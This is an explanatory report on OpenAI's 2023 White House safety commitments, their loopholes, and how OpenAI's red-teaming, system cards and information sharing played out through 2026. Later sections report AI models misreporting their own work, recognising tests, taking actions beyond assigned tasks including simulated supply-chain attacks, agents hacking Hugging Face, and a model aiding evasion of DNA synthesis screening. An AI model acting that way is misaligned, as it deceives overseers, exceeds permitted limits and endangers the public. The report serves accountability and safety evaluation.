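# OpenAI's July 2023 White House Commitments and the Post "Moving AI Governance Forward"

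## How the commitments were made in 2023 and what they say

On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House about how they would test, protect and label their AI systems. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Eight more companies joined that September. No law required the commitments and no regulator enforced them. They deal with generative models, which produce text, images, sound or video on request.

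OpenAI published the commitments on its website in a post titled "Moving AI Governance Forward". Most of the post is the White House's list of all eight commitments, reproduced word for word. In a short introduction, OpenAI describes the commitments as a step towards effective AI governance and promises more research that could inform regulation, such as ways to assess dangerous capabilities in models. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, is quoted as saying that the commitments bring "specific and concrete practices" to a discussion lawmakers were already having.

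OpenAI's post omits the preamble to the official version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In that preamble, the administration calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and adds that AI will need new laws and oversight. OpenAI linked to the official version, but the post alone makes it less clear that the White House meant the commitments as a stopgap.

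### From the May meeting to the July announcement

The commitments grew out of a meeting on 4 May 2023 between Vice President Kamala Harris, senior officials and four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden joined briefly. According to the White House, the group discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and protection against attackers. The July text covers all three subjects. The officials also told the companies to return in a month with ideas for rules to govern the industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed.

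Yao (2023), in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*, reported that Harris had secured an earlier pledge, at the May meeting, to let the public vet the companies' models. The vetting was to take place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* listed OpenAI among the companies that would submit their systems for testing there, at the White House's encouragement.

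On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He was one of several witnesses who implored lawmakers that year to regulate AI, according to *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report syndicated in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. OpenAI had therefore publicly asked for rules before the summer's negotiations, at a time when Congress was nowhere near agreeing on any. The Times reporters saw the commitments partly as a way for the companies to forestall or shape legislation and partly as a signal that they were taking the technology seriously.

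By 20 June the White House was saying publicly that it wanted commitments from companies. Fortune (2023) reported that the office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was preparing federal action on AI and that top officials were meeting about it two or three times a week. In a podcast interview that month, which Gulf News quoted, Zients said that regulation can be slow and that "we cannot afford to wait a year or two."

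According to the profile of Reed, his office put the document together with the companies. Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, gave a matching account on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024). He said the administration raised the need for voluntary commitments in May, "worked with" the companies on them, and had the result in July. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) described months of behind-the-scenes lobbying. The White House fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also mentions a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity that the companies had requested and consultations with 20 foreign governments.

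None of these accounts attributes a clause to OpenAI or describes one that it resisted, and OpenAI declined to comment when reporters asked about the draft. Gulf News reported just before the announcement that the draft covered the most powerful existing models as well as future ones. The final text covers only models more powerful than the existing ones. Either someone narrowed the scope in the last days or the reporters summarised the draft loosely. If the scope was narrowed, the change excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

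Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended the announcement for the company, as Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted.

### The eight commitments

The White House grouped the commitments under safety (numbers 1 and 2), security (3 and 4) and trust (5 to 8). Each commitment has a one-sentence heading and a paragraph of detail, and one is sometimes worded more firmly than the other.

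The first commitment is to red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for dangerous abilities, misuse and failures. Companies must use both their own staff and outsiders, including independent experts, for every major public release of a new model within scope. They promise significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, for example whether a model makes it easier to design or obtain a weapon
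- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- what happens when a model can use tools and other systems, up to controlling physical equipment
- whether a model can copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

A company keeps this commitment if it can show internal and external tests in all five areas for each such release. The text uses the plain verb "commit", and its list of areas is more specific than almost anything else in the document. But the companies did not agree to a set number of testers, a minimum time for testing, or a finding that would stop a release. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that nothing obliges a company to brief its senior people on the results before they decide to launch. The commitment also allows outsiders to test an earlier version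 that may still change in training, instead of the finished model.

Under the second commitment, companies "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. This wording is weak, since a company can work toward something for years without achieving it. The detailed text also commits companies more firmly to establishing or joining a forum for developing shared safety standards, which is easy to verify. OpenAI co-founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement, though each member decides how much to tell the others.

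The third commitment is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Tim Fist, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments by researchers at a Washington think tank, compared them to a single software file containing billions to trillions of numbers. Under the heading, companies need only "invest in" security, which any spending would satisfy, but the detailed text is stricter. A company must limit access to people whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a secure environment, and run a programme to detect insider threats comparable to the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. The standard therefore depends on how the company protects its other secrets, which an outsider has no way to check.

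In the fourth commitment, companies agree to set up bounties, contests or prizes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws in systems within scope, or to add AI systems to bug bounties they already run. Compliance is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a programme exists and takes reports. It is somewhat unclear what the programme must cover. The text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness to reward, but a company might read the option of using an existing bug bounty as permission to pay only for ordinary security holes.

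The fifth commitment, the one most prone to misreading, covers ways for users to tell that AI made a piece of audio or visual content, either through provenance data (records attached to the file) or watermarks (signals embedded in the image or sound). Companies also promise a tool for checking whether a particular item came from their system. "Develop and deploy" is strong language, and a working watermark with a working detector would be good evidence of compliance, but the exceptions weaken the commitment considerably. The promise to mark content applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed the watermark, and no date limits how long development may take. Content that people can readily recognise as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice, is exempt. The commitment does not cover text at all. Axios listed text among the things companies would mark, an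 understandable mistake because the fact sheet refers broadly to AI-generated "content". Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS commentators, called the omission of text a missed opportunity, because the most powerful systems of the day mainly produced text.

In the sixth commitment, the firmest of the eight, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should include the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as a company can responsibly disclose them, along with the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can check whether a report includes these items. But the company judges which releases are "significant" and chooses when to publish, since the text sets no deadline.

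The sixth commitment is also the only one that requires OpenAI to report publicly on its conduct. The red-teaming commitment includes a promise to disclose testing and safety procedures, but that disclosure goes into the reports required by the sixth. Outsiders can see a bounty or a watermark because they use it. But OpenAI could spend less on security, share less information with other companies or give a research programme lower priority without having to tell anyone.

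The last two commitments are the loosest. In the seventh, companies promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks, and they "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The commitment sets no budget, headcount or output, so almost any active research programme would satisfy it, and only a company that dismantled its programme would clearly be in breach. In the eighth, they agree to support the use of frontier AI on problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and to back education and training for students and workers. An AI company would want to do much of this anyway because it involves finding uses for its product.

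### Which models, and for how long

A scope clause near the top of the text limits what the commitments cover in practice. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This restriction affects the commitments that are easiest to check, which are those on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports. It does not affect those on information sharing, societal research and beneficial uses.

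As Fist observed, this left out every system no more capable than GPT-4, as well as systems that are dangerous in one field but not broadly capable. So on the day of the announcement, the model-specific commitments did not apply to anything OpenAI had on the market. The clause also gives no way to measure "overall more powerful" and no comparison model for speech or video, although the fifth commitment is about such content.

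The word "current" is harder to interpret. It could refer to July 2023, which would fix the frontier at GPT-4 and its rivals of that summer, or to the time of each new release, which would let the frontier move.

Suppose OpenAI releases a model, Alpha, that outperforms everything on the market. Six months later it releases Beta, which costs a tenth as much to run and is weaker than Alpha at nearly every task, but is still far stronger than GPT-4. If the frontier is fixed, the commitments cover Beta, so OpenAI has committed to red-teaming it internally and externally, publishing a report on it, including it in a bounty program and protecting its weights while they are unreleased. If the frontier moves, Alpha has already pushed it past Beta, and none of these commitments apply to Beta, even if its low price brings it ten times as many users. Oddly, a moving frontier would also exclude Alpha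 if a competitor released something better the week before Alpha's launch.

The list of named models and the phrase "any currently released models" suggest that the frontier is fixed. But people in the field normally use "frontier" to mean a line that advances, and the clause gives its list only as an example. Neither the White House text nor OpenAI's introduction resolves the question. The difference matters more as models improve, because with a fixed frontier the commitments come to cover nearly every new general-purpose model, while with a moving one they cover only those more powerful than any before.

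The other sentence is the expiry clause, under which companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. It sets no end date, and a statement of intent is weaker than a promise. According to Gulf News, the draft tied expiry to legislation by Congress. The published wording mentions only "regulations", without naming a country or level of government, so a company could argue that a European or state law had ended its commitments. It is also unclear whether a law on one subject, such as public reports, would release a company from the other seven commitments. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, thought the clause understandable but warned that American legislation might take a long time, and they urged companies to set themselves stricter rules in the meantime.

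### What OpenAI already did

Several of the commitments covered work OpenAI had already begun or announced. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts to test the model in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI described this work in a system card, its term for a public report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In April it opened a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws in its products but not for getting a model to produce harmful text. On 5 July it pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people.

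OpenAI therefore mainly committed to continuing its existing red-teaming and public reporting. Bloomberg Government similarly judged that the package formalised and extended measures already under way at major AI firms. The new part was the promise to do both regularly. Before July, OpenAI could have skipped the system card for its next big model without breaking any commitment to the government.

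### First reactions

Critics first objected to the wording. Reporters in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser called the commitments largely "the lowest common denominator" and noted that every company could interpret them differently. For example, they wrote that the companies had promised strict security for model weights without specifying what that meant, and had strong commercial reasons to protect the weights anyway. Axios found no metrics for judging whether a company had kept its commitments. It also listed subjects the companies had not addressed, including disclosing training data, paying for copyrighted work and the effect of AI on jobs.

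The commitments also lacked a monitor. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology. The White House could not tell Axios when companies would report on their progress or when anyone outside would check it. Morar and Trivedi wanted target dates, independent audits and consequences for failure, which companies would define together with civil society groups. Under the commitments, companies consult such groups "as appropriate", and only while developing safety standards.

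The commitments also set no penalty for breaking them. Companies needed no outside approval to release a model, and Bloomberg Government noted that they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them. Paul Scharre of CNAS saw "a gaping hole" in how the commitments treated companies that deliberately release their model weights, as Meta had just done with Llama 2. An uncensored version of Llama 2 was online within a day. This objection applied less to OpenAI, which did not release GPT-4's weights.

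In an interview that Michigan Public carried, Zients said the administration would enforce the commitments with "every lever that we have in the federal government", but he named no particular lever and conceded that "we do need legislation." In July the only penalty for breaking a commitment was embarrassment. An executive order followed in October. Zients told Bloomberg Government that AI was "a moving target" and that the White House would have to work out a further round of commitments as the technology changed. Other officials defended the result as what was possible in a month, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*.

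A better argument for the deal than the shortage of time was that it got competitors to agree on a baseline. The signatories disagreed over matters such as whether to release weights, and a New York Times column excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House’s A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* counted it as progress to get such "bitter rivals" to agree to anything. Fist considered the deal meaningful because the seven companies included most of the organisations able to build a frontier model. A baseline that covers nearly the whole field makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, since a company that spends weeks on red-teaming can expect its rivals to do the same. Ee and O’Brien also thought a White House endorsement of information sharing might ease some researchers' fear that antitrust law would deter companies from cooperating on safety.

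The baseline can do this only if the companies believe that their rivals are keeping to it. Fist wanted mechanisms for companies to prove that they had met their commitments, especially on security, where he saw a big difference between measures on paper and measures that work. Buchanan later offered publicity as the mechanism. He told the Washington AI Network that the companies had made their commitments to the public as well as to the president, and that because they publish long reports on their tests, "everyone can hold the companies accountable." That is a fair answer for red-teaming and public reports, but it does not help with the security of model weights, where the companies promised strict safeguards but did not promise to disclose anything.

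## What OpenAI did under the commitments

Between July 2023 and December 2026, OpenAI regularly let outside experts test its models, gave the American and British governments access to them, and published system cards for most major releases. But staff and testers complained in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests, and in 2025 it released a model without the public report that the commitments arguably required. Outsiders know much less about what OpenAI tells its rivals and how well it protects its model weights.

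### Testing and public reports

Before the commitments, OpenAI recruited outside testers separately for each launch. In September 2023 it announced a standing Red Teaming Network and sought specialists in 26 fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, child safety and law. The network gave OpenAI the "independent domain experts" that the first commitment mentions. OpenAI chose who worked on each project and paid them for it, and some members would contribute as little as five hours a year. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, so they were not free to publish what they found, although OpenAI noted that it had published many earlier findings in system cards and blog posts.

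The first commitment also asks companies to advance research on red-teaming. OpenAI released two papers in November 2024, one on red-teaming with outsiders and one on automating it, and introduced them in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

In December 2023 OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, which specified when test results should stop a release. The commitments had no such rule. The framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staff rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each area, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), an internal Safety Advisory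 Group reviews the ratings and advises the company's leaders, and a board committee can delay a major release.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first big test of the framework. That July, the Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter who said that leaders had set a launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet it. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the tests took one week. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

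A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough. The team had done dry runs beforehand and had evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

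The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Testing the model in a hurried week did not break the commitments, which set no minimum time for testing, and the fallback meant that a bad result could have changed what OpenAI launched. But the Safety Advisory Group had little time to analyse the results, as the team had warned it in advance, and a hurried review is a weak check. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, about three months after people had started using the model. The sixth commitment allows this delay because it sets no deadline.

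On 29 August 2024 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on research, testing and evaluation, in which the institute's British counterpart also took part. The two institutes evaluated o1-preview and o1, models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, and the American institute published its o1 results that December. OpenAI said it tested with both institutes before launching its newest models, according to Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*

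The collaboration continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the American institute CAISI. In July 2025 CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own update, reports that CAISI first used this access to understand how the system was built. CAISI red-teamed the agent only after its release, when the public was already using it. It found new vulnerabilities and helped make the product safer.

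Complaints about speed returned in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that evaluators had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. Shorter tests are not always worse, since evaluators can automate some of the work and reuse tests they built for earlier models. Researchers inside OpenAI made a more damaging claim, that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. If they were right, OpenAI was neglecting an area that the first commitment names.

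When asked about the report, OpenAI pointed to a new version of its Preparedness Framework, published that month. The new version dropped persuasion and set two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI can release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges its safeguards sufficient. The earlier version also made the decision depend on OpenAI's rating of its own safeguards.

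### GPT-4.1 and the scope clause

Also in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The decision drew criticism, as eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* noted when the model reached ChatGPT a month later.

Whether OpenAI broke the sixth commitment depends on what the scope clause means by the "current industry frontier". If it means the frontier of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was well past it. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and GPT-4o was already an improvement on GPT-4. OpenAI would then have owed the public a report, unless it could argue that the release was not "significant". That would be difficult, because OpenAI soon offered the model in ChatGPT. If the clause means the frontier at the time of each release, GPT-4.1 fell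 outside the commitments, because stronger models were already on sale. OpenAI's o1, for example, was better at hard mathematics and science.

OpenAI's explanation works only if the frontier moves as more powerful models are released. OpenAI had used similar language two months earlier, when it wrote that it regularly published system cards for "new frontier AI systems". The clause is ambiguous enough that this is not a clear breach. But the sixth commitment is based on the idea that users should understand the abilities and limits of the systems they use, and that applies to a popular model even if it is not the most powerful one available.

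SplxAI, a security company, ran more than 1,000 simulated test cases and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI gave both models the same instructions, although OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. When SplxAI followed OpenAI's advice on writing instructions for GPT-4.1, the results did not improve. These are one company's tests of one kind of setup, but a system card could have warned developers about the problem before they switched models.

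OpenAI later published more about such models. In 2025 it opened a website with results on harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and false statements, and promised to update it after major model changes, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches AI safety hub*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and reports on jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment, among other things. OpenAI could easily have reported on GPT-4.1 in a similar addendum.

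### Outside tests of the 2026 models

By 2026 OpenAI was giving some outsiders much deeper access. The best-documented case is its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards, and SecureBio chose its own methods.

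The most important finding concerned requests for help in evading DNA synthesis screening, the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and runs separate filters that block harmful exchanges. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every time. Versions with all safeguards on had blocked the requests throughout, so the flaw was in the model's own refusals, which are the backup when someone gets past the filters or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. Eighteen days was far less than the six months that evaluators reportedly had with GPT-4, but it was enough to find a flaw and check the fix. SecureBio published its results on 2 December, two weeks after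 the release.

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the model's hacking abilities. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary users do not get the models in that state, so the result does not measure what the public can do with them.

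OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release, a clear improvement on GPT-4o's, which came three months after the model. According to a detailed review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and called it the first model it had released that was High for self-improvement. OpenAI also disclosed that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This last result weakens red-teaming in general, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

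OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI systems. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that the model sometimes took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the limits were explicit. OpenAI released the model anyway. Before the launch, it had announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

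But OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The White House text did not require this decision, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's internal tests could stop a launch. An accident that year also drew outside scrutiny. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

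### Sharing information with other companies

OpenAI kept its promise to "establish or join a forum" by founding the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Meta joined later, and by February 2025 the Forum included every July 2023 signatory except Inflection. In October 2023 the founders appointed Chris Meserole as the Forum's first executive director and announced a $10 million fund for AI safety (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023).

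Under the second commitment, members should be able to "develop, advance, and adopt" shared safety standards through such a forum. The Forum clearly develops standards, since it holds regular meetings and publishes technical best practices. Outsiders can less easily tell whether members adopt them, because members don't have to follow what the Forum publishes.

The commitment let members decide how much to tell each other. The Forum went further in March 2025, when it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These subjects closely match those of the second commitment, but the members do not publish what they share.

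The known exchanges are mostly about methods. Amazon told MLex, the news service for which Miller wrote, that it had helped host workshops on biological risks and on how outsiders should evaluate models. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and both published the results, but those models were already on the market. Warnings are most useful before a release, and there is no public record of OpenAI warning a rival.

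Part of the reason may be antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement. The commitments created no exemption, since the text OpenAI reproduced describes them as "consistent with existing laws and regulations".

Antitrust law most hinders cooperation on safety when the danger is new and the companies would need to act together. If OpenAI's testers discover a prompt that gets both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to ignore their safeguards, OpenAI can tell Anthropic without revealing anything about its business. But if the testers find that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus, warning other companies would also reveal what OpenAI is about to sell. If the companies then agreed to hold back similar models until they had a solution, they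 would be agreeing to limit supply, the kind of agreement that antitrust law exists to prevent. They might have a good defence, but their lawyers would probably advise against taking the risk.

### Sharing information with governments

OpenAI can speak more freely to governments than to its competitors. Its most substantial sharing has been the access it gave to the American and British institutes, because their staff could examine the models directly instead of relying on OpenAI's description.

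OpenAI says it also gives governments, civil society and other companies intelligence on attempts to abuse its models. It published four reports on the subject in 2024. The first, in February, covered hackers linked to foreign states, and the others covered deceptive uses such as a covert Iranian influence operation. These reports are the clearest public evidence that OpenAI shares information about real threats.

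Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI was also in contact with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps protect election systems, according to a letter from Makanju (2024) to Senator Mark Warner. She did not specify what they told each other. OpenAI also joined a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute's parent agency set up, and had a representative on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Taking part in such bodies counts as engaging with governments under the second commitment, but a company can do so without disclosing anything about a particular model.

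### Security, bounties and content marking

OpenAI has described how it protects model weights only in general terms. Its February 2025 update listed strict access controls, safeguards against insider threats, and penetration testing, in which security experts try to break into a system with the owner's permission. OpenAI had earlier outlined the security of its research supercomputers. These measures match the third commitment almost item by item. A company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences, but it could let an independent auditor inspect them and publish a verdict.

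The third commitment was meant to guard against employees and spies, but OpenAI now also has to protect its systems from its own models. In the GPT-6.2 system card, as Mowshowitz quoted it, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened internal security against "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior" as well as malicious people.

A year after the commitments, OpenAI's bug bounty still excluded problems with the models themselves, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In July 2025 OpenAI added a separate contest, with a top prize of $25,000, for a single prompt that could defeat ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. The contest rewarded finding "unsafe behaviors", the example given in the commitment, but only those involving biological risks.

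OpenAI did more to mark images. DALL·E 3, which followed the DALL·E 2 model named in the scope clause, came out in autumn 2023. In early 2024 OpenAI began attaching provenance data to its images under the C2PA standard, which uses cryptography to record where a file came from. OpenAI was slower to do this than Microsoft, which had started in late 2023 with the DALL·E 3 images its own products made. OpenAI later added the same data to videos from Sora, its video generator, and put an audio watermark in Voice Engine, a voice model it had not released to the public.

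C2PA data helps only while it stays attached to the file, and someone who wants to deceive people can remove it. OpenAI acknowledged this limit by describing the data as a trust signal when "retained by non-adversarial users". OpenAI also built a detector for DALL·E 3 images that avoids this problem by examining the image itself. Makanju told Warner that in internal tests the detector was highly accurate at distinguishing DALL·E 3 images from images not made by AI, even after cropping or compression. Some other edits could reduce its accuracy, and it was less reliable at telling DALL·E 3 images from those of other AI models. OpenAI opened it to selected testers, including research laboratories and journalism nonprofits. The fifth commitment asks companies to develop such a tool but does not say who should be able to use it, so OpenAI could comply without giving it to the voters and journalists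 who might need it.

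## How senators, journalists and researchers checked OpenAI

The White House appointed nobody to monitor the commitments, so anyone checking whether OpenAI kept them had to ask the company or judge from what it published. Members of Congress wrote letters, journalists sent questions, and in 2025 a group of researchers scored every signatory against the text of the commitments.

### Warner's letters of August 2023

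On 16 August 2023, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to the chief executives of all seven signatories, including Altman. Warner (2023) welcomed the commitments and noted that many of them matched what he had asked of OpenAI in April, such as putting more resources into internal security and documenting what its systems can and cannot do. He had also asked then for better documentation of training data, which the companies did not promise.

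Warner thought the commitments covered too few models. He urged OpenAI to extend all of them to its less capable models, which can be misused most often, partly because more people use them. He also asked for new consumer protection promises, under which OpenAI would use development practices, licensing terms and monitoring to prevent sexual images made without consent, social scoring, some uses of real-time facial recognition, and help with cyberattacks or with making biological and chemical agents.

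OpenAI does not seem to have acted on the request to cover more models. If it had, it would almost certainly have had to publish a report on GPT-4.1 under any reading of the scope clause.

### The Senate letter of July 2024

On 22 July 2024, a year after the commitments, five senators sent Altman a much less friendly letter. The signatories were the Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Warner, and the independent Angus King (Schatz, 2024). They cited five press reports from the previous ten weeks, including the Washington Post's account of the hurried GPT-4o tests. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* summarised the coverage as concerning the departure of several safety researchers, weaknesses that had led to a hack, and employees' worries about safety.

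The senators called the White House commitments "an important step" towards public trust in OpenAI. They then made twelve requests, with a deadline of 13 August:

- Request 1 asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what share it was devoting.
- Requests 2, 3, 4 and 6 concerned employees who speak up. The senators wanted OpenAI to stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and to remove other terms that could punish critics. They asked how staff could raise concerns, and whether OpenAI followed the rules against retaliation that it imposed on its own suppliers.
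- Request 5 asked how OpenAI would stop criminals or foreign states from stealing its models and research.
- Requests 7 to 9 covered testing before release: whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems, whether such experts would have a role in its governance, and whether US agencies could test its next foundation model.
- Requests 10 and 11 covered what happens after release, including how OpenAI watches for misuse and whether it would publish assessments of the effects of models already in use.
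- Request 12 asked for documentation on how OpenAI planned to meet its commitments to the Biden administration.

Only request 12 named the commitments, but several others dealt with subjects they covered, including independent testing (the first commitment) and protection against theft (the third). The senators went further than the White House by asking for government testing before release and assessments of models already on the market, neither of which OpenAI had promised in 2023. Request 12 asked OpenAI for a written account of how it would carry out the commitments, which the White House had never required of any company.

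### The 20 percent pledge

The 20 percent pledge in request 1 came from OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, not from the White House commitments made sixteen days later. The senators correctly cited that announcement as their source. The pledge is easy to confuse with the seventh commitment, which also promises safety research. But that commitment sets no budget, so OpenAI could abandon the pledge without breaking the commitment.

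People also disagreed about what OpenAI had pledged. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, on aligning superintelligence. The senators described the pledge as 20 percent of "its computing resources", and NDTV and VentureBeat described it the same way when they reported OpenAI's answer. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 1,000 units three years later, the original pledge would require 20 units in total, while the senators' version would require 200.

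The purpose of the pledge was also in dispute. Altman wrote on 1 August 2024 that the 20 percent was for safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI had said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so the computing power was not reserved for the Superalignment team alone. But the work was supposed to address AI much smarter than people, and counting the computing power used to make the current ChatGPT refuse harmful requests would stretch the pledge considerably. The senators also cited a Fortune report from May 2024 that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge. By then both leaders of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and Leike had said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

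### OpenAI's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the senators on 31 July, well before their deadline. He wrote in response to request 1 that OpenAI continued to uphold the 20 percent pledge over several years, but he did not give the share it had spent so far.

Kwon gave more concrete answers about employees. According to NDTV, OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Kwon also described an "Integrity Line", opened in March 2024, for staff to raise concerns anonymously, and an employee handbook that prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency.

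Kwon was less clear about tender offers, in which a private company lets employees sell some of their shares. The senators had asked OpenAI to remove any power to exclude its critics from these sales. Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but a former employee can keep all their shares and still have no way to sell them.

On testing, Kwon said a Deployment Safety Board approved the release of models above a certain capability level, and a new safety and security committee was reviewing the company's processes. He also said OpenAI was moving towards an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. The two sides announced that agreement four weeks later, so request 9 had a result, although the talks had begun before Kwon replied.

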